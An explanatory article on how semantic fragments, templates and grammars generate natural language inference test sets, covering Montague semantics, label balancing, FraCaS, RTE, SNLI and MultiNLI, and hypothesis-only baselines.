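# Test sets generated from semantic fragments: how templates and grammars probe language understanding in models

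## What a semantic fragment is and how it becomes a test

A semantic fragment is a small, exactly specified part of a natural language such as English. Its definition lists the sentence forms that belong to it and states when a sentence of each form is true. No such list exists for all of English, but one for a few constructions and a short vocabulary fits on half a page. A computer can then work out whether one sentence in the fragment follows from another.

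Logicians and linguists began writing fragments around 1970 to study meaning. Researchers later used them to test language models. A program draws sentences from the fragment, computes how they are logically related, and stores them with the answer. It can generate thousands of test items, and the researcher knows which words and constructions each answer depends on. The 346 problems in FraCaS (1996), the first large suite of inference problems, were instead written by hand.

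The usual task is natural language inference (NLI). Each item has a premise and a hypothesis, and the model must pick one of three labels. In Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann's *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (2022), the premise may entail the hypothesis, contradict it (entail its negation) or be neutral towards it. If the premise is true, an entailed hypothesis must be true, a contradicted one must be false, and a neutral one may be true or false. Researchers call the label that counts as correct the gold label.

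*Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment* (2026) points out that the neutral label covers both pairs on unrelated topics and pairs whose hypothesis merely adds detail to the premise, and that human annotators agree on it less often than on the other two labels. Inside a fragment the disagreement goes away because neutral has an exact meaning, which is that the hypothesis can be either true or false when the premise is true. But the label still covers both kinds of pair, which causes trouble for anyone who builds a generator.

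### Montague's method

The approach goes back to Richard Montague, a logician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Universal grammar* (1970), he wrote that the basic aim of semantics is to characterise true sentences and entailment, and he denied that natural languages differ in any theoretically important way from the artificial languages of logicians. Logicians and philosophers of the time commonly believed that ordinary language was too unruly to analyse this way. Montague responded by taking a small piece of English and analysing it completely. He began his best-known paper, *The Proper Treatment of Quantification in Ordinary English* (1973), by promising the syntax and semantics of "a certain fragment of a certain dialect of English".

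*Formal Semantics* (Partee, 2011), a history of the field by a linguist who was Montague's colleague, reports a likely motive for Montague's work, based on an account from his student Hans Kamp. Montague had co-written a logic textbook that defined its formal languages precisely but relied on students' feel for English to translate sentences into them. It bothered him that nothing in the book explained what made a translation correct. A generated test also needs an explicit account of what its sentences mean. If someone had to judge the meaning of ten thousand sentences by feel, the gold labels would be only as reliable as that person's intuition.

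Montague paired each syntactic rule for combining expressions with a semantic rule for combining their meanings. This pairing is based on compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends only on the meanings of its parts and how they are put together. Meanings are relative to a model, which in logic is an imagined situation consisting of some individuals and a specification of which of them each noun and verb applies to. This sense of "model" is unrelated to language models.

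"Every artist sings" shows the rules at work. The derivation below adapts a modernised example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Montague Semantics* (2011).

| Expression | Where it comes from | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| artist | word list | artist(x): x is an artist |
| sings | word list | sings(x): x sings |
| every | word list | λP λQ ∀x (P(x) → Q(x)) |
| every artist | "every" applied to "artist" | λQ ∀x (artist(x) → Q(x)) |
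| Every artist sings | "every artist" applied to "sings" | ∀x (artist(x) → sings(x)) |

The symbol ∀x means "for every individual x", and the arrow means "if … then". Each λ marks an empty slot for a property. The word "every" has two slots. Combining it with "artist" fills the first, and combining the result with "sings" fills the second. The result is the condition that whoever is an artist in a situation sings in it. No step requires a judgement about the sentence as a whole, so the same steps yield truth conditions for sentences nobody has written before.

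Entailment can then be defined without a separate theory, since one sentence entails another if the second is true in every model in which the first is true. In the encyclopedia's example, "John walks and sings" entails "John walks". The meaning of "walks and sings" is the overlap between the set of walkers and the set of singers, so if John is in the overlap, he is also in the set of walkers.

To describe his fragment completely, Montague had to keep it small. The 1973 fragment has only three determiners, "a", "the" and "every". Partee found pages in Montague's files with failed attempts at "no" and "any", and leaving out plurals also excluded most other quantifiers. Some sentences in the fragment have more than one reading. "Every man loves a woman" can mean that all the men love the same woman or that different men may love different women, and Montague gave it a separate derivation for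 each reading. Before using such a sentence in a test, the designer must decide which reading the gold label follows.

### Sentence forms paired with formulas

Montague's rules are more than a simple test requires. The logician Ian Pratt-Hartmann later used a definition that doesn't specify how the sentences are produced. In *Semantic Complexity in Natural Language* (2015), he defines a fragment as a naturally delimited set of sentences together with truth conditions that native speakers would generally accept. In *More Fragments of Language*, he and Allan Third study how hard it is for a computer to decide whether a given set of sentences describes a possible situation. Although the definition wasn't made for testing, it suits a test generator well, because the generator has to decide much the same thing for every item.

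His first example is the language of the classical syllogism, which has four forms:

| Sentence form | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Every p is a q | ∀x (p(x) → q(x)) | whatever is a p is a q |
| No p is a q | ∀x (p(x) → ¬q(x)) | whatever is a p is not a q |
| Some p is a q | ∃x (p(x) ∧ q(x)) | at least one thing is both |
| Some p is not a q | ∃x (p(x) ∧ ¬q(x)) | at least one thing is a p and not a q |

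The letters p and q stand for nouns. Under the first formula, "Every artist is a beekeeper" is true if there are no artists, a convention that some speakers resist.

Each row is a template, a sentence pattern with slots. Pratt-Hartmann also gives the fragment as a grammar in which a sentence consists of a noun phrase and a verb phrase, a noun phrase consists of a determiner and a noun, and each rule carries a piece of meaning, as in Montague. The grammar produces the four forms and two more, "Every p is not a q" and "No p is not a q", which Pratt-Hartmann calls awkward. These two add nothing that the other forms cannot express, and many readers would take "Every artist is not a beekeeper" to mean that not every artist is one, which is not the meaning the rules assign to it.

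A grammar can produce sentences of any depth because its rules can apply to their own output, whereas a list of templates only reaches the depth its author wrote out. Once Pratt-Hartmann adds transitive verbs and relative clauses, a noun phrase can contain a clause that contains another noun phrase, and so on without limit. The grammar therefore also accepts "Every artist who some beekeeper who some carpenter admires despises hates some dentist" and assigns it a definite meaning. That sentence is so hard to parse that a wrong answer on it would be poor evidence about anyone's grasp of "every".

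### A generator with ten nouns

The four templates and a list of ten nouns (artist, beekeeper, carpenter, dentist and six more) are enough for a working generator. It fills p and q with two different nouns, because using the same noun twice would produce "Some artist is not an artist", which is false in every situation and therefore entails everything. With ten choices for p and nine for q, the fragment has 4 × 10 × 9 = 360 sentences. Any sentence can be the premise and any can be the hypothesis, which gives 360 × 360 = 129,600 ordered pairs.

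To label a pair, the program checks which combinations of true and false are possible for the premise and hypothesis. For example, the premise might be "No artist is a beekeeper" and the hypothesis "No beekeeper is an artist". If the hypothesis were false, somebody would be both a beekeeper and an artist, which would make the premise false too. No situation makes the premise true and the hypothesis false, so the label is entailment.

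The premise "Every artist is a beekeeper" contradicts the hypothesis "Some artist is not a beekeeper" because the premise rules out any artist who doesn't keep bees.

For a neutral pair, the program needs two situations in which the premise is true, one where the hypothesis is also true and one where it is false. The premise "Every artist is a beekeeper" and the hypothesis "Every beekeeper is an artist" form such a pair. Both are true in a village whose only inhabitant, Ann, is an artist and a beekeeper. If Bob, a beekeeper who is not an artist, moves in, the premise is still true but the hypothesis is false.

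If the program drew pairs at random, about 119 in every 120 would be neutral, and a model that always answered "neutral" would score 99.2 percent. A premise of the form "Every p is a q" settles only two of the 360 hypotheses, since it entails itself and contradicts "Some p is not a q". "No p is a q" settles four, since it entails itself and "No q is a p" and contradicts "Some p is a q" and "Some q is a p". "Some p is a q" also settles four, and "Some p is not a q" settles two. The average is three in 360, or one in 120.

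Of the 540 entailments among the 129,600 pairs, 360 are trivial because the hypothesis repeats the premise. The other 180 all swap the nouns in a "no" or a "some" sentence. Schlegel and colleagues observe that a single sentence seldom has an interesting formal consequence; here, only one pair in 720 is an entailment that doesn't repeat the premise. A larger vocabulary makes non-neutral pairs even rarer. With a hundred nouns there are 39,600 sentences, but each premise still entails or contradicts only three of them on average, so one pair in 13,200 is not neutral.

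The generator therefore has to choose a label first, such as contradiction, and then search for a pair that fits it. If it chooses each of the three labels equally often, random guessing will be right about a third of the time.

Even with equal numbers of each label, a model could find the neutral pairs by comparing nouns, without looking at "every" or "no", if the program picks those pairs at random. Entailments and contradictions always use the same two nouns in both sentences, but nearly 99 percent of all possible neutral pairs do not. The designer therefore takes neutral pairs only from the 1,800 in which premise and hypothesis share both nouns. In *LogicSkills*, Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026) apply a similar remedy in a much larger generator. For each conclusion that follows from a set of premises, they add five that do not follow but use the same names and predicates.

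In the ten-noun set, the form of the hypothesis still hints at the label. With repetitions left out, an entailed hypothesis always has the form "No p is a q" or "Some p is a q", while the other two forms occur only with the labels contradiction and neutral. If the labels were equally common, someone who saw only the hypotheses could get about 53 percent right by answering "entailment" to the first two forms and "neutral" to the rest. Restricting all hypotheses to "no" and "some" removes this advantage, but then the order of the nouns never changes the answer, so the set no longer tests whether a model can distinguish "Every artist is a beekeeper" from "Every beekeeper is an artist". Adding a second premise is a better solution. "Every artist is a beekeeper" and "Every beekeeper is a carpenter" together entail "Every artist is a carpenter", and two premises allow more than 46 million combinations.

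### What the designer has to decide

Regularities of this kind can arise even when a test is carefully designed. In *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) built problems from facts ("Alice is smart"), rules ("If smart and cautious, sad") and a question about whether another adjective applies to Alice. Each problem has at most 30 adjectives and 120 rules. If problems were drawn uniformly, over 99.99 percent would have 30 adjectives and 120 rules, because there are so many more ways to write a large problem than a small one. The researchers therefore used two other methods. In one, the program first fixed the size of the problem, then drew facts and rules and computed the answer. In the other, it first chose which adjectives were true, then drew facts and rules consistent with that choice.

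Both methods can produce every problem in the space. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on yes-or-no problems from the first method. It correctly answered 95.5 percent of new six-step problems from that method, but only 57.3 percent of six-step problems from the second. BERT has the capacity to solve both kinds, since the researchers also set its parameters by hand so that it solved every problem in the space. They attribute the trained model's errors to its reliance on statistical cues, such as the number of rules. Adding a rule can never undo a proof, so the answer is "yes" more often in problems with more rules, and any ordinary way of sampling will reproduce this pattern. The researchers could even out the number of rules, but other cues remained, and they argue that removing them all at once is infeasible.

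If the test items are a random tenth of everything the generator produced, a model can do well on them with the same cues it used in training. An out-of-distribution test differs from the training items in some way that the designer has chosen. In the ten-noun fragment, one could train on five of the nouns and test on the other five, with 80 sentences in each set. Success would show that the model had not just memorised pairs of words, though it might still be relying on the form of the hypothesis. One could also hold back a sentence form, a depth of nesting or, as Zhang and colleagues did, a method of sampling. Each choice tests a different kind of generalisation, so a single accuracy figure means little unless one knows what was held back.

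The choice of word list, or lexicon, can make the labels wrong. The formulas treat nouns as interchangeable symbols, so the program labels "Some pet is a poodle" and "Some pet is a dog" as a neutral pair, while any English speaker would say the first entails the second. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) distinguishes everyday entailment, which holds the meanings of ordinary words fixed, from formal entailment, which lets them vary freely. A designer can choose nouns with unrelated meanings, or record in the lexicon that poodles are dogs and let the program use that fact. Rabern and colleagues tried a third approach. They wrote every sentence once in English and once in nonsense words in the style of Lewis Carroll, such as "All raths are uffish". Averaged over ten language models, accuracy at picking the valid conclusion was 83.0 percent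 in English and 84.4 percent in nonsense, which suggests that associations between familiar words did little to help or hinder these models.

Gold labels can come from three sources. For the ten-noun fragment, a short rule is enough, because a table of which form settles which would cover every case. Larger fragments may have a calculus, a set of inference steps that the program applies as it builds the sentences, so that each item is generated with its label. Where neither is practical, the program translates the sentences into formulas and passes them to a theorem prover, software that determines whether a conclusion follows. Rabern and colleagues use a prover called Z3. The labels still depend on the translation. If the formula for "every" is wrong, or ordinary speakers would dispute it, every label that relies on it will be wrong or disputable too.

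Test sets need to be balanced in difficulty as well as in labels. Most random problems are easy because their sentences either clash obviously or are barely connected. In *Pushing the Limits of Rule Reasoning in Transformers through Natural Language Satisfiability*, Richardson and Sabharwal (2021) therefore pick logic problems known to be hard and translate them into English.

### Training, fine-tuning and prompting

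One of the two ways to use a finished set of items is to fine-tune a language model on thousands of labelled pairs and then test it on pairs left out of that training. A language model consists of a very large number of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a first round of training, called pretraining, a program adjusts them step by step so that the model predicts the next word or a missing word in a vast amount of ordinary text. Fine-tuning continues the adjustment on a smaller set of examples for one purpose. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) notes that it may change all the parameters, some of them, or only a few added for fine-tuning.

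In prompting, the researcher describes the task in words and reads the model's reply, without changing the model's parameters. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) studies how people and models label such pairs. A prompt in the study defines entailment as the case where the hypothesis is "definitely true given the premise", gives matching definitions for the two other labels, and asks for a single letter. The program reshuffles the letters for every item, because models tend to choose certain letters and positions whatever the question.

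Fine-tuning and prompting measure different things. A fine-tuned model has been trained on the generator's output, so its score may reflect the cues described above. A prompted model has not, unless the items were already in its training text, but it can fail because it misinterprets the instructions or follows a different convention about what "every" implies.

*LogicSkills* contains both procedures. Rabern and colleagues tested ten models from 2024 and 2025 on three tasks: choosing the conclusion that must follow, translating a sentence into a formula, and describing a situation that shows an argument to be invalid. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 86.3 percent on the first task and 10.0 percent on the third. OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length before answering, scored above 95 percent on all three. A test that scores only labels would therefore miss that a model can be good at choosing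 them but poor at producing the situations that justify them.

They then fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on 200,000 examples of translation and of invalidating situations. Its accuracy at translation rose from 8.3 to 95.7 percent. Its accuracy at choosing the valid conclusion, which was not part of the fine-tuning, fell from 36.7 to 21.3 percent. The replies suggest that this drop came mostly from failing to choose a conclusion, not from worse reasoning. Before fine-tuning, 97.3 percent of replies chose a conclusion. Afterwards only 61.0 percent did, and the rest continued in the style of the training examples. Among the replies that did choose, accuracy fell only slightly, from 37.7 to 35.0 percent.

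## FraCaS: 346 hand-written inference problems

By the early 1990s semanticists were working with several formal theories of meaning, some descended from Montague's, that seemed more different than they were. A European research project called A Framework for Computational Semantics, or FraCaS, set out to compare them. Its partners were research groups in Amsterdam, Edinburgh, Saarbrücken, Stuttgart and Cambridge. The test suite is chapter 3 of the project's deliverable D16, *Using the Framework*, which Cooper, Crouch and colleagues published in January 1996.

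The consortium wrote the suite because its members held that the ability to draw inferences is "centrally constitutive" of semantic competence. On this view, someone who cannot tell that "Some delegates finished the survey" follows from "Some delegates finished the survey on time" has not fully understood the sentences. A natural test is then to give a system a text and a claim and ask whether the claim follows. Both must be in ordinary language, since a test in the notation of one theory would favour that theory. The consortium had no working systems to rank. Its members reported that no commercial application had a substantial semantic component, and building a program to solve the problems was outside the project's scope.

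Cooper and colleagues also insisted on including inferences that fail. A suite of only valid inferences would be open to "conscious and unconscious cheating", because a system could get full marks by always answering "yes". But invalid inferences are hard for a program to identify. A program that has found no proof may not have searched for long enough, and no procedure can settle every case in first-order logic, the logic of the formulas in the previous section. They considered using only claims that the text either proves or refutes, and thought this acceptable as a first step. But people easily see that countless things do not follow from what they read, and Cooper and colleagues wanted to test that ability too, so they included "don't know" as a third answer.

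The FraCaS team wrote that solving these short problems "should perhaps not be counted for very much". Most of them resemble logic textbook exercises, with one or two premises that bear directly on the question. Making the same inference from several pages of text is much harder, because the system must first find the relevant sentences.

### Five schemas, sixteen determiners

The first section of the suite covers determiners such as "every", "few" and "at most ten". It contains five schemas, and under each the authors wrote sixteen problems, one for each of sixteen determiners, which makes 80. One schema is:

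Q As are Bs and all Bs are Cs → Q As are Cs

Q stands for the determiner, and A, B and C stand for groups of things. The schema describes a form of monotonicity, since it replaces B with the more general C and asks whether the sentence stays true. It holds for some determiners and fails for others. The next schema goes the other way, from a general term to a more specific one. Four of the determiners give these answers:

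| Subject | Specific and general term | Specific to general | General to specific |
|---|---|---|---|
| some delegates | finished the survey on time / finished the survey | Yes | Don't know |
| no delegate | finished the report on time / finished the report | Don't know | No |
| few committee members | from Portugal / from southern Europe | Don't know | Yes |
| at most ten commissioners | spend a lot of time at home / spend time at home | Don't know | Yes |

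The differences depend on whether the quantifier sets a minimum or a maximum. If all Bs are Cs, then at least as many As are Cs as are Bs. "Some" sets a minimum, so if some As are Bs, some As are Cs. "No", "few" and "at most ten" set a maximum, and the number of As that are Cs may exceed it even when the number that are Bs does not. For example, if eight commissioners spend a lot of time at home and five others spend a little, then at most ten spend a lot of time there, but thirteen spend some. In the other direction, from Cs to Bs, the number can't increase, so a maximum still holds but a minimum may not.

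The "no" in the last column looks like an exception only because of how the authors worded the question. They asked whether any delegate finished the report on time, and if no delegate finished it at all, the answer is "no".

This template was filled by hand, and the problems differ in more than their determiners, whereas a program would have put all sixteen determiners into the same sentence. The "few" problem has three premises, including one that says people from Portugal are from southern Europe. The "some" problem has one premise and requires the reader to know that finishing on time means finishing. If a system solves the "some" problem but fails the "few" problem, the cause could be the word "few" or the longer chain of premises.

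Writing the problems by hand also led to mistakes. In problem 69, residents of western countries can travel freely within Europe, and the question is whether residents of major western countries have the right to live there. The official answer is "yes", although the premises don't establish that people who can travel in Europe can also live there. The three preceding problems are about travel, and this one was probably meant to be too.

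The answers for "many" and "few" rest on different ways of counting. If many British delegates obtained interesting results, FraCaS labels it unknown whether many delegates did. That makes sense if "many" means a large share, since the British may be a small part of the whole. But FraCaS also answers "yes" to whether few female committee members are from southern Europe, given that few committee members are. In a committee of 100 whose only southern Europeans are its four women, few members are from southern Europe, yet every female member is. The "yes" is right only if "few" means a small number, whatever the size of the group. Anyone writing a generator would have had to define both words first, and would at least have noticed the choice between a share and a number.

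### What the suite contains

Most later work uses a machine-readable edition by MacCartney, *The FraCaS Textual Inference Problem Set*. He kept the original questions and added a declarative hypothesis for each, so that "Did some delegates finish the survey?" became "Some delegates finished the survey." His edition has 346 problems with 536 premises in total, and 192 problems have only one premise. The 346 problems cover nine topics, the largest being quantifiers (80 problems) and time (75).

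The answer is "yes" in 180 problems (52 percent), "don't know" in 94 (27 percent) and "no" in 31 (9 percent). The other 41 (12 percent) have different or more complicated answers. A system that always answered "yes" would be right on about half the problems. The suite also gives little evidence about whether a system can recognise a contradiction, because only 31 problems have a plain "no" answer.

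Some of the irregular answers are ones a helpful person might give. One problem states that few great tenors are poor and asks whether any are, and the official answer is "Not many". Other answers depend on how one reads the sentence. Problems 87 and 88 both state that every representative and client was at the meeting and ask whether every representative was. The answer to 87 is "Yes, on one reading", where the sentence is about every representative and every client. The answer to 88 is "Don't know, on one reading", where it is about people who are both. Including both answers is sensible for comparing theories, because a good theory should produce both readings, but it makes scoring harder, because a system that always gives the same answer to the same text cannot match both. MacCartney used his own judgement to convert such answers to "yes", "no", "unknown" or "undefined".

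An editor's comments can also assume a theory of meaning. The first premise of problem 2 is that every Italian man wants to be a great tenor, and the second is that some Italian men are great tenors. The question is whether any Italian men want to be great tenors. MacCartney calls the second premise "unnecessary and irrelevant". But it is necessary under the formula for "every" in the previous section, because the first premise would be true even if there were no Italian men. The official answer is "yes" either way, but the answer would be disputed if the second premise were removed.

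In *A French Version of the FraCaS Test Suite*, Amblard, Beysson and colleagues (2020) note that the original document gives four of the 346 items (numbers 276, 305, 309 and 310) only as linguistic examples, which leaves 342 inference problems.

A more serious limitation is that FraCaS has few problems for each phenomenon. Each combination of determiner and schema occurs once, so a system that answers correctly may understand "at most ten" or may have guessed. Only eight problems are about verbs. If we treat these as a random sample of such problems, a system that solves six of them could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from 35 to 97 percent.

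Other hand-built suites are larger. *A Test Suite for Inference Involving Adjectives* (Amoia and Gardent, 2008) contains some 3,000 sentence pairs covering about 40 inference patterns. One pattern involves dropping the adjective. A red table is a table, but an alleged murderer may not be a murderer. Amoia and Gardent took most of the sentences from the web, simplifying them where needed, and labelled each pair with its pattern so that users can see which kind of inference a system gets wrong. They followed guidelines issued in 1994 by the TSNLP (Test Suites for Natural Language Processing) project, which call for systematic coverage, neutral vocabulary and a principled choice of positive and negative cases.

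### Translations and human judgements

Researchers have translated all or part of FraCaS into Farsi, German, Greek, Mandarin, Swedish and French, and a Japanese suite departs from the original where the language requires it. In *A Bilingual Treebank for the FraCaS Test Suite*, Ljunglöf and Siverbo generated the Swedish version with a grammar instead of translating it sentence by sentence. They wrote a grammar and a 531-entry lexicon for the English sentences, translated the lexicon, and used a Swedish grammar to produce sentences from the same syntax trees. They judged 86 percent of the results to be good Swedish.

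A correct translation can still change the problem. In English, "Mary used her workstation" entails that Mary is female, because of "her". Amblard and colleagues found that in French only the name "Mary" supports this answer, because the possessive agrees in gender with the word for "workstation".

They also tested whether people agree with the official answers. Seven French speakers answered all 342 problems, choosing between true, false and not enough information. Any two of them gave the same answer about 73 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected by chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.55. Everyone who took part to a substantial extent gave the same answer on 149 problems. An earlier study had put 15 of the problems to speakers of English, Greek and Slovenian. On those 15, many people in both studies disagreed with the official answer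 when it was "don't know". One of these problems asks whether John, "a former successful university student", is a university student. He may have left, or he may still be studying with less success.

Some of this disagreement comes from translation, and some from people using what they know about the world. It still affects how to interpret every score on the suite, because a system that reasoned like an ordinary careful reader would not get 100 percent.

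Inference problems built from real text can have unclear answers too. *A corpus of precise natural textual entailment problems* (Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis, 2018) lists artificial sentences and unclear answers among the drawbacks of FraCaS. It then examines Recognizing Textual Entailment (RTE), a series of test sets whose premises come from existing texts. Three experts judged 150 problems that RTE labels as entailments, and half of their 449 judgements expressed some doubt. In one problem, the premise reports that an atomic bomb exploded on Hiroshima, and the hypothesis is that one was dropped there. An expert objected that bombs can explode without being dropped. FraCaS also has doubtful answers, but its premises were at least intended to contain everything the reader needs.

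### How logic-based systems scored

Builders of logic-based systems adopted the suite because its problems separate linguistic phenomena so neatly, but most attempted only part of it. An early system that covered all the topics, though only the problems with a single premise, was the natural-logic system that MacCartney and Christopher Manning presented in 2007. It reasons about the words of a sentence directly instead of translating the sentence into a formula. Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis (2020), in *FraCaS*, give its accuracy as 59 percent. That is not far above the 52 percent that always answering "yes" would score on the whole suite, although the two figures cover different sets of problems.

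Bernardy and Chatzikyriakidis built the first system to handle all nine topics. It converts each sentence's syntax tree into a formula using Montague-style rules, then passes the formula to Coq, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). The table compares its accuracy with that of their 2019 system, which did not cover time.

| Topic | Problems in the suite | 2019 system | 2020 system |
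|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers | 80 | 96% | 93% |
| Plurals | 33 | 82% | 79% |
| Anaphora (what pronouns refer to) | 28 | 86% | 79% |
| Ellipsis (words left out) | 55 | 87% | 81% |
| Adjectives | 23 | 95% | 95% |
| Comparatives | 31 | 87% | 65% |
| Time | 75 | not attempted | 73% |
| Verbs | 8 | 75% | 75% |
| Attitudes (saying, seeing and the like) | 13 | 92% | 85% |
| All | 346 | 89% | 81% |

The percentages leave out a few problems that the systems did not attempt. Two earlier systems by other researchers covered only quantifiers, plurals, adjectives, comparatives and attitudes, and scored 50 and 69 percent on 174 problems.

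Problem 279 shows how the 2020 system works. The premise is "Smith wrote a novel in 1991" and the hypothesis is "Smith wrote it in 1992." The system gives each verb a start time and an end time, so write(Smith, x, t₁, t₂) means that Smith wrote x from t₁ to t₂. For some novel x, the premise places t₁ and t₂ in 1991, and the hypothesis gives the same x times t₃ and t₄ in 1992. The system also uses a principle called unicity of action: if the same action by the same person on the same object has two pairs of times, the pairs are identical. So t₁ = t₃ and t₂ = t₄, which is impossible because the years do not overlap, and the answer is "no". In problem 280 the hypothesis is "Smith wrote a novel in 1992." This may be a different novel, so the principle does not apply and the answer is "don't know".

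Unicity of action is not a law of logic, since Jones can leave a building twice. The system's designers apply it everywhere because nothing in FraCaS contradicts it, and they say that the need to cover the suite guided their account of time. They scored the system on the problems they had designed it for, so the 81 percent measures how much of the suite one consistent theory can explain. That is close to what the consortium wanted to know in 1996, but the score does not estimate how the system would do on new sentences.

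The system also has an advantage because it takes its syntax trees from Ljunglöf and Siverbo's collection instead of parsing the English itself. Half of the sentences their grammar covers have five or more possible trees, and one has 33,048. Choosing the right tree is part of understanding a sentence, and people had already done this for the system.

The table also shows that phenomena can interfere with each other. Adding a treatment of time lowered the score on comparatives from 87 to 65 percent. The sentence "ITEL won more orders than APCOM did" leaves out a second "won", and each winning needs its own time period. The system introduced the periods before it filled in the missing verb, so it produced the wrong meaning. Problems that isolate one phenomenon would seldom reveal this kind of fault.

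### Language models

Beauchemin, Tremblay and colleagues (2025) included a 346-item French version of FraCaS in *COLE*, a collection of 23 French language tests. They tested 95 language models on it, giving each a description of the task but no worked examples. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, had the best score, at 66.27 percent. Models trained to reason at length, including o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, scored lower. Beauchemin and colleagues conclude that reasoning models still struggle with structured logical reasoning.

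The ranking suggests a problem with the test at least as much as a weakness in the models. In the *LogicSkills* experiments, o3 outscored GPT-4o at formal logic, so weaker logic is unlikely to explain why it scored below GPT-4o-mini here. The number of items suggests that the set includes the four problems with no question. Many of the others have answers that depend on how a sentence is read, and French speakers were unanimous on fewer than half. A model that notices a second reading may lose marks for it. The paper cites as its data source a corpus of quotations in French news with the same name, so it is unclear which translation it used. The authors also warn that models may have been trained on the test items, which could have raised scores. The newest models in the comparison date from 2025, so the results do not show what models of late 2026 can do.

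In a pilot study for a Portuguese version, Avais, de Paiva and Real (2026, *Textual Inference in Portuguese*) gave seven translated problems to the free versions of three chatbots in August 2025, running each problem ten times. They report that, going by each chatbot's most frequent answer, ChatGPT solved six problems and Maritalk and Evaristo, two systems made for Portuguese, solved four each. However, the run-by-run answers printed in the paper give lower totals for Maritalk and Evaristo. ChatGPT failed only on a problem whose correct answer is "don't know". The premises are that every Canadian resident can travel freely within Europe and that every Canadian resident is a resident of the North American continent. The question is whether every resident of that continent can travel freely within Europe. ChatGPT answered "no" all ten times, which is reasonable to believe about the world, but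 the premises do not determine the answer.

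## Crowd-written inference data and the HANS templates

An answer to a FraCaS problem is correct only if it follows from the premises. In 2005, language technology researchers began a series of competitions with a looser standard, closer to how people read a newspaper. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) defines entailment for the first competition. A text entails a hypothesis if someone who reads the text would typically infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". The reader may use common background knowledge, such as the fact that a company has a CEO.

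In one pair, the text describes a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that the cardinal died in 1993. The annotators labelled the pair true. The hypothesis doesn't strictly follow, since he might have been wounded in the shooting and died in 1994. Dagan and colleagues accepted such cases because they had practical software in mind. A question-answering program needs a passage that supports its answer, and it is usually enough for the passage to make the answer highly plausible.

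The first Recognising Textual Entailment (RTE) set has 1,367 pairs, drawn mainly from news. They are modelled on the successes and failures of seven kinds of software, including translation and question answering. Two people judged each candidate pair and agreed on about 80 percent. Dagan and colleagues discarded the pairs on which the judges disagreed, then removed another 13 percent of the original pairs because they looked controversial. This made the labels more reliable but also removed the pairs on which readers differ.

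The organizers of the first competition had asked annotators to avoid a strong link between entailment and shared words. The annotators seem to have overcorrected, because pairs with very high overlap were negative more often than positive, and several competing teams noticed. For the second competition, Bar-Haim, Dagan and colleagues took most pairs from the output of working systems to make them more realistic (*The second pascal recognising textual entailment challenge*). In the early competitions, systems only had to decide whether entailment held. The fourth introduced a three-label version, according to Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues in *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*.

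### Hypotheses written to order

The RTE sets were too small to train a neural network. To build a larger set, Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. About 2,500 workers helped produce the 570,152 pairs of the Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) corpus, described in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*.

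Each worker saw the caption of a photo, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions: one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave "There are animals outdoors" as a true caption, "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" as one that might be true, and "The pets are sitting on a couch" as a false one.

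The photo was meant to help workers decide when two sentences contradict each other. "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" only if both describe the same sinking. Annotators who never assume a shared event will find almost no contradictions, but if they always assume one, a sentence about a judge's appointment to the Supreme Court contradicts a sentence about somebody's lunch. Two captions of one photo describe the same scene, so the worker knows to assume a shared event. The sentences themselves don't include that assumption. Some dogs can run through a field while other pets sit on a couch, so a program that used only truth conditions would label that pair neutral rather than a contradiction.

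Four more workers labelled each of about 57,000 pairs, and the label chosen by at least three of the five people became the gold label. About 98 percent of the pairs received a gold label, and all five people agreed on 58 percent. Agreement was lowest for neutral, with a kappa of 0.60, compared with 0.72 for entailment and 0.77 for contradiction.

Photo captions seldom mention time, belief or possibility. For *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) therefore took premises from ten kinds of text, including fiction, government reports, travel guides and telephone calls. Their corpus, MultiNLI, has 433,000 pairs from 387 workers. Following instructions similar to those for SNLI, the workers used each premise "and what you know about the world" to write one sentence that was definitely correct about the situation, one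 that might be correct and one that was definitely incorrect. Only five of the ten kinds of text appear in the training data, so researchers can test a model on unfamiliar ones. The rate of unanimous labels was almost the same as in SNLI.

In both corpora, a sentence counts as entailed if a paid worker regards it as definitely correct after a few seconds' thought. This makes the items more varied and natural than those in FraCaS, but no rule determines their labels.

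### Guessing the label without the premise

The workers knew which label they were writing for, and their wording gave clues to it. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural network on hypotheses and labels without the premises. If such a model does better than always choosing the most common label, the hypotheses must contain clues, as they did in the ten-noun fragment. The table shows the network's accuracy on five of the ten datasets they examined.

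| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Most common label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote one for each label | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI | workers wrote one for each label | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SICK | rules altered existing sentences, workers labelled the pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| SPR | templates filled from existing annotations | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| DPR | a program replaced a pronoun with a noun | 50.0% | 50.0% |

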